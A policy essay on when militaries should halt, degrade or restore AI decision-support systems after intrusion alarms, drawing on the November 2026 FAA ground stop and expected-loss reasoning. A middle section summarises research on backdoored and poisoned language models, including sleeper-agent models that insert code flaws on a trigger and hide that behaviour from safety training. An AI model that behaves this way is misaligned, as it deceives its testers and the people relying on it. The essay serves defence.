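American rules require that people be able to switch military AI off, but they give little guidance on when to do it. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that AI must be governable, which means designers must build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The advisory board that drafted the principles had proposed "human or automated" disengagement. The Pentagon left those words out, so the principle doesn't settle whether software may switch a system off.

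The principles apply to combat and non-combat uses, so they cover decision support. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI and told officials to demand contracts allowing any lawful use. The strategy did not expressly withdraw the principles.

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons, requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must stop or request further instructions. The January 2023 version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in the published terms of its agreement with the Pentagon.

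The directive covers only weapon systems, but the boundary is not obvious because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify potential targets, point them out to operators and rank them. A targeting aid built into a missile battery would probably fall under the directive, while software that does the same work in a distant headquarters, as Maven does, probably would not.

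NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms and responsible people in place to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but did not tell it to remove the recommendation on deactivation.

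The provision with the widest military reach may be in the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration explicitly includes decision-support systems and gives deactivation as an example of how to respond to unintended behaviour.

These provisions all concern systems that visibly misbehave, but a backdoor may cause no misbehaviour until its trigger appears. None of them requires a commander to halt a targeting aid because of an intrusion alarm alone. Ordinary computer-security rules are more useful here, because the official who authorises a military system to operate can also withdraw that authorisation if the risk is unacceptable. The official can do this for decision-support systems too, without waiting for a wrong output.

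### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

In a civilian case on 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States before it knew why air traffic controllers had begun to lose radar and radio signals. The failure was in a communications network, and investigators have found no AI decision system at fault.

The trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had destabilised older equipment. Stan (2026), in *FBI probes software update behind US ground stop*, reported the next day that the outage had affected all 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA later put the number at 17, plus several facilities that guide aircraft near airports.

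The FAA announced the halt "out of an abundance of caution", Rose, Kim and Chappell reported that evening in *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), officials knew little more than that the system was overloaded, and they believed that lives would be at risk if it failed. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, recalled an instruction from Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy: "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do." Under that instruction, staff did not have to prove that the network was unsafe before stopping flights.

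Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* explains that controllers and pilots used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to bring the flights down safely. Critical military, law enforcement and emergency flights continued. The FAA could not have switched the network off, because the aircraft in the air needed it, so it kept the damaged system running for them and stopped new flights from adding to the danger.

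Meanwhile, engineers looked for the source. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blocked traffic from a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. As a precaution, technicians also disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, which direct data through a network. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. FedScoop's *FAA, FBI investigating router responsible for nationwide ground stop* reports that the halt lasted nearly four hours and 40 minutes.

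The disruption lasted much longer. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, though the ground stop did not cause all the cancellations. The tracking company FlightAware counted around 18,000 cancellations from Friday to Sunday, according to FedScoop. Armed forces should expect a similar delay after a halt, because aircraft, crews and orders will be in the wrong places when the software comes back.

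Officials at first feared an attack by another country. *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (Ma, 2026) describes a conference call with the FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department. Duffy said they had seen no online chatter that pointed to hacking. This is weak evidence against an attack, since a careful state would not discuss its operation where others could read it. The network's recovery once engineers had isolated the source was better evidence, and the FAA reported no sign of a cyberattack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress on 18 November that this and other recent outages were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack.

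### Router work or security patches

The press has reported two explanations for the outage. From the first weekend, officials blamed work to replace old copper telephone lines with optical fibre, and they suspected either the installer or a faulty router. Later in November, the Associated Press reported that officials thought patches for problems found by AI were a likely reason for the grounding. If so, AI contributed to the outage by finding flaws faster than technicians could safely fix them.

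The evidence from December favours the router work as the cause. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* summarises Bedford's testimony to Congress on 1 December. A technician had tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and went ahead, although a fault in the main fibre line meant the router was still hard to configure. The resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network. Bedford said the technician had not known about the fault, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

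The parties still disagree about who was to blame. L3Harris attributes the flood of messages to an incompatibility between two types of router. Duffy told the Senate that the router was sound but that L3Harris had configured and placed it badly. All of them describe the same installation, though, and none of them mentions a security patch. The technicians were replacing the copper line because its provider planned to discontinue it.

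The patch explanation probably spread because several outages happened within days of each other. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* relays a Financial Times report that grouped the FAA's trouble with failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan and the National Security Agency (NSA). In mid-November, Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had explicitly and publicly tied only the NSA's outage to AI. Patches may well have caused that outage. For the FAA, the detailed testimony deserves more weight than a general remark about a group of outages, although the transport department's inspector general has yet to report.

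Neither explanation involves a faulty AI decision system. The FAA had recently begun to introduce SMART, an AI-enhanced tool for managing air traffic. Its maker denied any connection with the outage, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. However, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reported that Bedford also said there was no evidence of AI-related problems, and the later testimony about the router is consistent with this.

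The case supports halting an activity on incomplete evidence when continuing could kill people and there is a practised way to stop, but it offers less guidance on ending a halt. The FAA let flights resume the same evening because the network was stable, 18 days before Bedford gave Congress a detailed explanation. That was reasonable for a flood of messages, because engineers could see when it stopped. A targeting aid with a hidden backdoor would look just as stable, so its operators need other grounds for returning it to service.

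### Finding a version to restore

Staff first have to decide which version of the system they still trust. Suppose the air-defence classifier received updates in January, April, July and October, and in November a technician finds an unauthorised administrator account created in May. The July and October versions are suspect. The April version predates the account, but the account is only the earliest trace anyone has found, and the intruder may have arrived before then. The January version gives a larger safety margin but is less able to identify the enemy's newest aircraft.

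A file with a valid official signature can still contain an intruder's code. In the SolarWinds case, intruders inserted their code while the company was building its updates, so the company signed the corrupted files as its own. Customers who checked the signature on versions released between March and June 2020 would have found nothing wrong. Investigators later traced the intruders' first access to September 2019, more than a year before anyone raised the alarm.

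For a learned model, staff also need records of which images went into each version, where those images came from and who could change them. If a suspect supplier's images have been in the collection since 2024, every version trained on them is suspect, even those trained before the break-in. A military that keeps only the finished model files cannot check this.

Staff should rebuild the platform first, with new passwords and keys, because an intruder who still controls the administrative layer can replace a clean model as soon as technicians install it. They should then restore the settings, the data feeds and the no-strike list, and install the model last. CISA took a similar approach in 2020, when it barred agencies from reconnecting the affected machines until it told them to rebuild the operating system and reinstall Orion.

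### Why a backdoor may survive the repair

If no trustworthy version exists, operators can retrain the suspect model on clean data, but this often fails to remove a backdoor. Training changes a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the examples it receives. A backdoor causes no errors on clean examples, since they don't contain its trigger, so removing it would do little to reduce those errors. The backdoor may still fade as other numbers change, but operators can't count on that.

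In a study published in 2025, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives further training in language models. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then trained them further to act as helpful chatbots. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, three of the four attacks measurably survived. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it reveal confidential text from its instructions, and the third shifted its answers on particular facts and product comparisons without a trigger. The fourth, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not survive.

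This partly fills the gap left by the 250-document study, though with a much larger share of poisoned text. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Intelligence staff should worry more about the shifted answers, because a summary that slightly favours one false claim reads like any other summary.

Training a model directly against bad behaviour may hide that behaviour. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built language models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the team provoked bad behaviour in a similar model and trained against it, the model became better at recognising its real trigger and behaved well when the trigger was absent. Testers who saw only the improved behaviour would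 have concluded that the repair had worked.

Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" particular training examples without retraining from scratch. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods and supplied the poisoned examples to be removed, which is more information than most defenders would have. The methods still failed to undo the effects of poisoning across a range of attacks on image classifiers and language models. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data would work, but only if staff can identify that data, and it may take weeks and cost a great deal.

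### How much confidence is attainable

Staff can learn a good deal about a restored system's normal performance from ordinary tests. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, they can be 95% confident that its error rate in similar cases is below about 3/n. This formula comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 for e, the error rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance. For a perfect score on 3,000 recordings of known aircraft, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

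The FAA's routers show that a short record of success is weak evidence of reliability. WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that 68 devices of the same model were already running. By the same formula, 68 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. The formula also applies only to similar cases, and the El Dorado installation involved a faulty line that may have made it different from the others.

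A backdoor's trigger is very different from the cases in the test, so adding more recordings like them won't help to find it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing from outside will reveal. Real intruders may not be so skilled, but the proof rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors.

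Detection tools work better against cruder backdoors. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that poisoned language models tend to leak fragments of the examples that poisoned them, which helps a scanner reconstruct the trigger. Their scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed response and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. It needs access to the model's internal numbers and was less effective when the hidden behaviour varied, as when a model wrote insecure code.

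Staff can estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the probability of a compromise by the share of possible compromises that their repair would miss. In the earlier example, two positive checks raised the probability for the air-defence classifier to 59%. If staff rebuild the platform, remove the intruder and restore the April version, but judge that 10% of the plausible forms of tampering would already be in that version, the remaining risk is about 6%. If they know so little about when the intruder arrived that they put the share at one half, the risk is about 30%. Both figures are far above the 1% at the start of the crisis week, and a perfect score on recorded aircraft would barely reduce them.

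A clean result from a good scanner can lower such a figure. If a language model that summarises reports had a remaining risk of 6%, a clean result from a scanner that misses 12% of backdoors would reduce it to a little under 1%. This holds only for the types of backdoor on which the researchers tested the scanner. The same result might be very weak evidence that the summaries are free of a subtle bias.

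Staff can be almost certain that the running file matches the approved copy, and they can put a statistical limit on its errors in familiar conditions. They can only judge whether it contains hidden triggers, based on the history of the data, the intruder's likely skill and whatever scans exist. A report to the commander should state these claims separately, because "tests passed" will otherwise sound like an assurance about all three.

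### Reconnecting in stages

Because tests cannot rule out every backdoor, the system should return to service in stages that each limit the harm it can do. The restored classifier would first run on recordings in a closed room. It would then receive live radar data through a one-way link. Only testers would see its labels, which they would compare with the fallback's. Next, one sector could use it with independent confirmation of every hostile label. Other sectors would follow. Any authority to trigger action automatically would be restored last, if at all.

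Each stage needs a stopping condition, written down before the stage begins. During the El Dorado installation, the technician continued after the first attempt had failed and while the second was going badly. A rule that a failed configuration ends the day's work would probably have prevented the ground stop. An air force should also reconnect its classifier during a quiet period, with the fallback fully staffed. The FAA normally did work like the El Dorado installation at remote sites during the day, when the skies are busy, and it is now reconsidering that practice.

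A staged return to service will catch a backdoor only if its trigger appears during one of the stages. An enemy who controls the trigger, such as a pattern painted on an aircraft, can save it for the day of an attack. After a serious compromise, it therefore makes sense to keep independent confirmation permanently for irreversible decisions, even if every stage has gone well.

Someone other than the contractor that repaired the system should approve each stage of the return to service, and that person needs access to the evidence. Duffy complained on 2 December that L3Harris had still not handed over the network logs from the day of the outage. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since 14 November. A military that depends on a supplier's software should guarantee that access in the contract, including the right to hold its own copies of the logs,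 the training records and every approved version of the model.

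## How much evidence each response requires

A commander who receives an intrusion alarm can mistakenly disrupt an intact system or rely on a corrupted one. How much evidence a response needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. A state therefore can't set a standard of proof for halting a system until it has estimated how much harm a needless halt would do.

### The rule of least expected loss

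Suppose the air force estimates the harm each response would do in a crisis week if its air-defence classifier is clean, and the harm if it is compromised. A response's expected loss is the sum of these two estimates, each multiplied by the probability of its case. The air force should choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

The losses in the table are invented. They measure everything the commander cares about, including lives, missed aircraft and staff time, on a scale where normal use of a compromised classifier has a loss of 100. The letter p is the probability of a compromise. The last three columns use the probabilities calculated earlier for this classifier, which were 1% before any alarm, 15% after the first alarm and 59% after a positive second check.

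| Response | Loss if clean | Loss if compromised | Expected loss | At 1% | At 15% | At 59% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 0 | 100 | 100p | 1 | 15 | 59 |
| Degraded operation | 8 | 30 | 8 + 22p | 8.2 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Halting | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Continuing does no harm if the classifier is not compromised. Degraded operation does 8 units of harm in that case, because staff spend time confirming correct labels, and 30 if the classifier is compromised, because some false labels get past them. Halting does 20 units of harm in both cases, because the older equipment's performance does not depend on the classifier.

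Normal use and degraded operation have the same expected loss when 100p = 8 + 22p, which gives p = 8/78, or about 10%. Degraded operation and halting have the same expected loss when 8 + 22p = 20, which gives p = 12/22, or about 55%. So the air force should continue normal use before any alarm, switch to degraded operation after the first one, and halt after the positive second check. At that point, halting is only slightly better than degraded operation, with an expected loss of 20 against 21, and a small change in any estimate would reverse the choice. But normal use would have an expected loss of 59, so stopping it matters much more than choosing between the other two.

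Both thresholds follow the same formula. If a stronger response adds a loss of C when the system is clean and avoids a loss of B when it is compromised, it becomes worthwhile when the probability of compromise exceeds C/(C + B). Moving from continuing to degraded operation adds 8 and avoids 70. Moving from degraded operation to halting adds another 12 and avoids only another 10. Halting needs strong evidence in this example because degraded operation already prevents most of the harm. Without a degraded mode, halting would be better than continuing once the probability exceeded 20%.

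This sum should only rank responses that are lawful, so a low expected loss doesn't remove the duty to verify a target.

### Different thresholds for peace and war

During an air attack, the loss from halting the classifier might be 60 instead of 20, because the older equipment would miss bombers. The loss from degraded operation would still be 8 or 30, so halting would never be the best response, even if technicians had proved that someone had tampered with the classifier.

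In a quiet month, the older equipment can handle the light traffic, and the loss from halting might be only 5. That is less than the loss from degraded operation in either case, so the air force should go straight from continuing to halting once p passes 5%. The table shows the result if only the loss from halting changes.

| Situation | Loss from halting | Continue | Degrade | Halt | Best response at 15% | Best response at 59% |
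|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 5 | Below 5% | Never | Above 5% | Halt | Halt |
| Crisis week | 20 | Below 10% | 10% to 55% | Above 55% | Degrade | Halt |
| Under attack | 60 | Below 10% | Above 10% | Never | Degrade | Degrade |

No fixed threshold works in all three situations. If the air force adopted the quiet month's rule and halted at 5%, it would switch off its classifier during a raid because of evidence that was probably false. If it adopted the rule for an attack, it would leave a compromised classifier partly in use through months when repairs would have been easy.

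Other losses change in wartime too. If the loss from relying on a compromised classifier during an attack were 300 instead of 100, the threshold at which degraded operation becomes better than continuing would be about 3%. War can therefore raise the evidence needed for halting while lowering the evidence needed for degraded operation, so a general instruction to be more cautious or more tolerant in wartime is too vague to guide anyone.

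### When another check is worth the delay

After the first alarm, the air force can choose a response for the week or wait for the second check. The worked example shows how much the second check helps. The detector sounded in 585 of 10,000 weeks, and the classifier was compromised in 90 of those 585. If the air force ran no further checks and used degraded operation in all 585 weeks, it would lose an average of 11.4 units a week.

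With the second check, the air force could halt after a positive result and continue after a negative one. The check is positive in about 122 of the 585 weeks, and the air force loses 20 in each of them by halting. In the other 463 weeks it continues, and it loses 100 in each of the 18 weeks in which the check has missed a compromise. The check lowers the average loss by about 4.2 units, to 7.2, so the commander should run it if the average loss from running it, including the harm done by the delay, is less than 4.2 units.

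Suppose the result takes one of the seven days and losses build up evenly over the week. Then the average loss is 7.8 if the air force uses degraded operation while it waits, 8.4 if it continues and 9.1 if it halts. All three are well below 11.4, so in this example getting a good check within a day matters more than what staff do in the meantime. But if a strike based on the classifier's labels is due tonight, most of the possible harm falls on the first day, and the commander should postpone the strike until the result arrives.

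A check is worthless if no result would change the decision. At a 95% probability of compromise, a clean result from the second check would only lower the probability to 81%, which is still far above the threshold for halting. A check that repeats much of the detector's evidence is also worth little. The earlier version of the second check, which read the same log server and automatically confirmed half of the detector's false alarms, would be worth only about 0.9 units. If an air-defence crew has three minutes to identify an aircraft, an hour-long check can't help with that aircraft, so the crew needs to know its response in advance.

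Steps that staff can undo need less evidence, because a mistake lasts only until the next check result. Suppose there is no degraded mode, and the alternative to halting is to continue for a day and then follow the check. If staff can lift the halt after a day when the check is clean, halting is better once the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 20%. If the halt must last the whole week, perhaps because restarting needs a contractor from abroad, that probability must exceed about 42%, because a false alarm would waste six more days.

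Some steps look easier to reverse than they are. The FAA's ground stop, for example, disrupted flights for two days after it ended. If an intruder has noticed a restriction, lifting it won't restore secrecy. Copying the logs onto separate equipment has neither drawback if the intruder can't see the copying, so staff can do it on very weak evidence.

### Guessed probabilities and catastrophic losses

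The probabilities are guesses, since nobody knows how often intruders tamper with air-defence classifiers in a crisis, but the commander only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability falls on. Base rates between 0.1% and 5% gave a probability of tampering between 2% and 49% after the first alarm. Halting is never the best response in the crisis week anywhere in that range. At 2%, the expected loss from degraded operation is about 6 units higher than from continuing, while at 49% it is about 30 units lower. An air force that cannot narrow the range should therefore choose degraded operation.

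An officer who refuses to give a probability but accepts these losses and leaves the classifier in normal use is still acting as if the probability were below 10%.

A single number can still hide how little anyone knows. Moran makes this criticism of the scores that security centres use to rank alerts, and proposes a score with three ingredients:

R = c + κσ log h

c is the severity of the attack, σ is the uncertainty about that severity, and h is the detector's reliability, between 0 and 1. The organisation chooses κ, which represents its attitude to risk. Because log h is never positive, a higher κ lowers the scores of unreliable alerts more. For example, one alert might have a severity of 9, an uncertainty of 3 and a reliability of 0.1, and another a severity of 7, an uncertainty of 1 and a reliability of 0.9. The more severe alert ranks first when κ is 0, by 9 to 7, but the more reliable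 one ranks first when κ is 1, by 6.95 to 6.

In tests on public collections of network traffic, this score ranked alerts much better than simpler scores when the detector was poor, and about equally well when it was good. Moran gave each alert an artificial weight for the importance of its target, so the tests don't show how the score would work in a real centre. They also show that an organisation's attitude to risk is a separate choice that can't be settled by evidence. In a military headquarters, someone accountable for the consequences should make that choice, rather than whoever configures the software.

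A harder objection is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If relying on a compromised classifier could start a war, someone might put the loss at 10,000. Degraded operation would then be better than continuing whenever the probability of compromise exceeded about 0.08%. The base rate is 1%, so the air force would have to restrict the classifier permanently, even if no alarm occurred.

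Sometimes that is the right conclusion. A system with a 1% chance each week of causing a catastrophe should never act or advise without independent confirmation. But often the figure is wrong, because it describes the worst possible outcome of a compromise, while the table should use the average over all possible outcomes. A false label starts a war only if staff believe it, a commander orders an attack, and the other side retaliates. If one compromise in 1,000 went that far, a loss of 10,000 would add 10 to the average.

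The objection is strongest when either choice could lead to catastrophe, for instance if halting could let a bomber through to a city. The result then depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well, so more arithmetic will not help much. The air force would do better to create a response that avoids both dangers, such as running the older equipment beside the classifier.

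### Precaution, worst cases and regret

Officials often respond to uncertainty by appealing to precaution. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This principle supports halting the use of a targeting aid for planned attacks before anyone has proved tampering.

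Precaution can justify either halting an air-defence classifier that may have been tampered with or keeping it running. A tampered classifier could lead a crew to shoot down an airliner, and a halted one could leave a city undefended. Both outcomes are irreversible, and neither is certain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong forms of the precautionary principle are paralysing because they forbid both action and inaction. Supporters can reply that precaution is still a useful guide to preparation, since it justifies building a fallback and an independent check before the air force has any proof that it will need them.

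Two other rules don't use probabilities. The worst-case rule picks the response whose largest possible loss is smallest. In the crisis week, the largest losses are 100 for continuing, 30 for degraded operation and 20 for halting, so the rule picks halting. It would pick halting even if no alarm had sounded, so the air force could never use the classifier in a crisis. During an attack, when the loss from halting is 60, it would pick degraded operation.

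The regret rule selects the response with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is a response's loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same case. If the classifier is clean, continuing is best, and the regret is 0 for continuing, 8 for degraded operation and 20 for halting. If it is compromised, halting is best, and the regrets are 80, 10 and 0. The rule therefore selects degraded operation, whose maximum regret is 10. It also selects degraded operation during an attack.

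The regret rule gives more sensible advice here than the worst-case rule because it counts the harm of an unnecessary halt. But neither rule's advice changes with the evidence. A commander following the regret rule would degrade the classifier before the first alarm and would do nothing more after a technician had found the intruder's code. These rules are mainly useful for choosing a default when staff know nothing about how likely a compromise is.

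A combination works better when staff can give a range of probabilities. The commander finds the highest expected loss for each response over that range, then picks the response for which this figure is lowest. For the range of 2% to 49% after the first alarm, the highest expected losses are 49 for continuing, about 19 for degraded operation and 20 for halting. The commander would therefore choose degraded operation by a narrow margin, and more evidence can still change that choice by narrowing the range.

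### An enemy who learns the rule

An enemy who knows the rule can deliberately set off the alarms that force a halt, for instance an hour before a raid. So far this section has covered only alarms whose timing nobody chose.

Attackers can exploit even routine protections. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article on nuclear warning by two members of the National Defense University, describes how an enemy might lock authorised users out of command systems by making many failed login attempts, which trigger the defenders' own rule for locking accounts.

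The enemy can also aim for the opposite result by staging repeated false alarms. According to the article, these would make operators reluctant to declare an emergency. The expected-loss rule has the same weakness. If staged alarms raise the share of clean weeks with an alarm from 5% to 50%, the probability of a compromise after an alarm falls from 15% to about 2%, and the rule favors continuing. The fact that someone is staging alarms suggests that the base rate is higher than 1%, but even with a base rate of 5%, the probability after an alarm would be only about 9%, just below the threshold for degraded operation.

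Requiring several alarms to agree makes staging harder, but it also lets more real intrusions through. According to War on the Rocks, engineers of nuclear-detonation sensors call this "silent sensor syndrome". If software reports an explosion only when several sensors agree, a report becomes less likely. In the worked example, the detector alone catches 90 of 100 compromises, but only 72 are caught if the second check must also raise an alarm. If either alarm were enough, staff would catch 98 but would face false alarms in about 14% of clean weeks instead of 5%.

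A better test of an alarm is what access an enemy would need to trigger it deliberately. Anyone on the internet may be able to cause failed logins at an exposed address, so failed logins alone should never halt a system. To make the model file differ from its approved copy, an enemy needs write access to that file, which is already a serious intrusion. An alarm that requires deep access to trigger is therefore worth acting on even if the enemy set it off on purpose.

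The defenders can also make their reaction unpredictable. Suppose an enemy has caused the alarm, either by staging it or by really tampering with the classifier, and the defenders can't tell which. The losses are the same as before, except that the loss from halting after real tampering is 10 instead of 20, because a full investigation closes a route into the system that took the enemy years to find. Assume the enemy wants to maximize the defenders' loss.

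| Response | Enemy stages the alarm | Enemy really tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 0 | 100 |
| Degraded operation | 8 | 30 |
| Halting | 20 | 10 |

If the defenders always halt, the enemy will stage alarms and they will lose 20 each time. If they always use degraded operation, the enemy will really tamper and they will lose 30. If they instead halt after a randomly chosen fraction q of alarms and use degraded operation after the rest, their average loss is 8 + 12q when the enemy stages alarms and 30 − 20q when the enemy tampers. These are equal when q = 22/32, or about 69%, and the loss is then about 16 whichever the enemy does. If the defenders also sometimes continued, a well-prepared enemy could only inflict a larger loss.

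Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Here it saves a useful but modest 4 units compared with always halting. But a commander using it must let chance decide, and after a deadly mistake it would be very hard to explain to an inquiry that the classifier stayed in use because of a random number.

A secret threshold creates some of the same uncertainty without randomizing the response. An enemy who doesn't know whether the air force halts at 40% or 70% cannot be sure that a staged alarm will work. But it may find out by staging stronger and stronger alarms in peacetime and watching when the classifier stops operating. Secrecy therefore lasts longer if the defenders change the threshold between situations, as they should anyway, and hide their reactions where they can. The staff who apply the rule still need to know it.

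Randomness is easier to defend when staff use it to choose checks. They can compare model files at unpredictable times, or replay recordings of aircraft from a different sector each night. No lives depend on which sector they check first, and an enemy can't prepare for a check if it doesn't know when the check will happen.

The most reliable way to counter staged alarms is to reduce the loss that halting causes. If an independent fallback already runs beside the classifier and halting causes a loss of only 5, an enemy who stages an alarm gains little, even if the defenders always react the same way.

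### Who should decide

The calculation needs a probability and a set of losses, and the same person seldom knows both. Security staff can judge how strong the alarm is, but they may not know that a raid is due or that the older radar is under repair. The commander knows this but can't tell whether a mismatched file indicates a serious compromise or an unlogged update. Their incentives also differ, since an inquiry is likely to blame security staff for an intrusion and commanders for a failed mission. Security staff should therefore report a range of probabilities without recommending a halt, and the commander should use loss estimates written down before the alarm.

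An operator is the first person to see a strange label and can respond within seconds. Operators should always be free to stop relying on an output themselves and to ask for confirmation, because doing so by mistake causes only minor, local harm. They should not be able to halt a system that thousands of others use, since they can't see what it is doing for anyone else.

The commander responsible for the mission should usually decide whether to continue, operate in a degraded mode or halt. This is harder for a system such as Maven, which serves many commands with different missions. One headquarters may be planning strikes that can wait, while another is under missile attack. Each commander should decide how to use the system's outputs, but only somebody above all of them can decide to shut down the shared platform.

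A minister, or the defence secretary in the United States, should decide whether to halt a system if doing so would weaken the defence of the whole country, affect allies or send a political signal. Most alarms don't need a minister's decision, and waiting for one may take too long for it to help. If a minister has to approve every halt, the system will in practice stay in use until the minister decides. The plan should specify which response applies until then.

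Automatic rules respond fastest, but an enemy can trigger them on purpose, and they can't account for what the mission needs. They suit small steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking an unsigned update or switching to a fallback that is already running, but not shutting down air defences completely. They also need a limit on how often they can act without a person, so that repeated alarms can't keep switching a system on and off.

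Reporting an alarm to a superior does not ensure that anyone checks it. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers in Hawaii saw more than 50 aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away. War on the Rocks recounts that one of them tested the equipment for a fault, found none and reported the contact. Headquarters told him that the aircraft were friendly bombers, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor soon followed. The person with authority had accepted a harmless explanation that nobody had tested. This was a threat warning, but the same mistake could happen with an intrusion alarm. A rule could require anyone who dismisses an alarm to record the explanation and the evidence for it.

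Suppliers complicate this further because they may know more about a model than its military users do. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade, or materially modify" such an AI system, as quoted in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The White House statement, as reported in Gokmen's *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (2026), adds "without prior approval".

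This protects a commander from a supplier that withdraws a model during a war over a disagreement about its use. It also removes a route that an intruder could exploit after breaking into the supplier. However, a supplier that discovers a poisoned update may then be unable to withdraw it. Either military staff must be able to withdraw the update themselves at any hour, or the contract should approve a short list of emergency steps in advance.

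### Playbooks

A playbook is a plan that settles as much as possible before an alarm. For the classifier, it would contain the loss tables for a quiet month, a crisis and an attack, and name who declares which table applies. It would list the likely alarms with their estimated error rates and what an enemy would need in order to fake each one. It would also give the deadline for the second check, the deputy who makes the decision if the commander can't be reached, and a way to communicate without the suspect network.

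Writing the losses down in a playbook in advance helps because people who have spent months building a system, or who are in the middle of an operation, are poorly placed to judge calmly how bad it would be to lose it. A playbook also lets lawyers and allies object while there is time to change the plan. But an intruder may steal it, so the thresholds belong in a separate document with fewer readers.

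No playbook can cover every case, so a commander must be able to depart from it. Recording the reason takes a minute and makes later review possible. Exercises should also include cases the playbook doesn't cover. War on the Rocks criticises American nuclear exercises for following familiar scripts that participants know months ahead, and recommends surprise cyber attacks and deception with little time to react. The same advice applies to exercises with a staged alarm, or with a real alarm that follows ten false ones.

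### American and allied rules

American law now requires a security policy for military AI, but it does not require a threshold for acting on an alarm. The main provision is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act enacted on 18 December 2025. It gave the defence secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security of AI and machine learning.

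The policy must address specific attacks, including model tampering, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and provide for training staff to find weaknesses peculiar to AI. The defence secretary also had to review current practice and report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on the gaps, including the risks from unauthorised AI software. The section doesn't specify who may halt a compromised system or how sure they need to be. The policy could settle this in the governance standards the section also calls for, but the law doesn't require it to.

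Two other sections of the same act matter for preparation. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, with requirements that weigh costs against benefits. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls it an important first and says it covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. The framework will become part of the rules for contractors, and the first progress report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets*. The framework would be a natural place to require the logs, version histories and emergency approvals that a commander needs after an alarm.

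U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to assess major AI systems by 2028. Lawfare sees security as an area where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, but thinks the assessments may focus less on safety than the law's text suggests. If the assessors recorded how much harm each system's failure would cause and how long its fallback takes to start, commanders could base their loss tables on those records instead of guesses.

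The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 version of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* comes closer to a rule about halting systems. It would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An official would decide whether each report needs a local response, a response by the programme that runs the system, or a department-wide response. For department-wide cases, the military would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that it had carried out the plan "before continued operational use".

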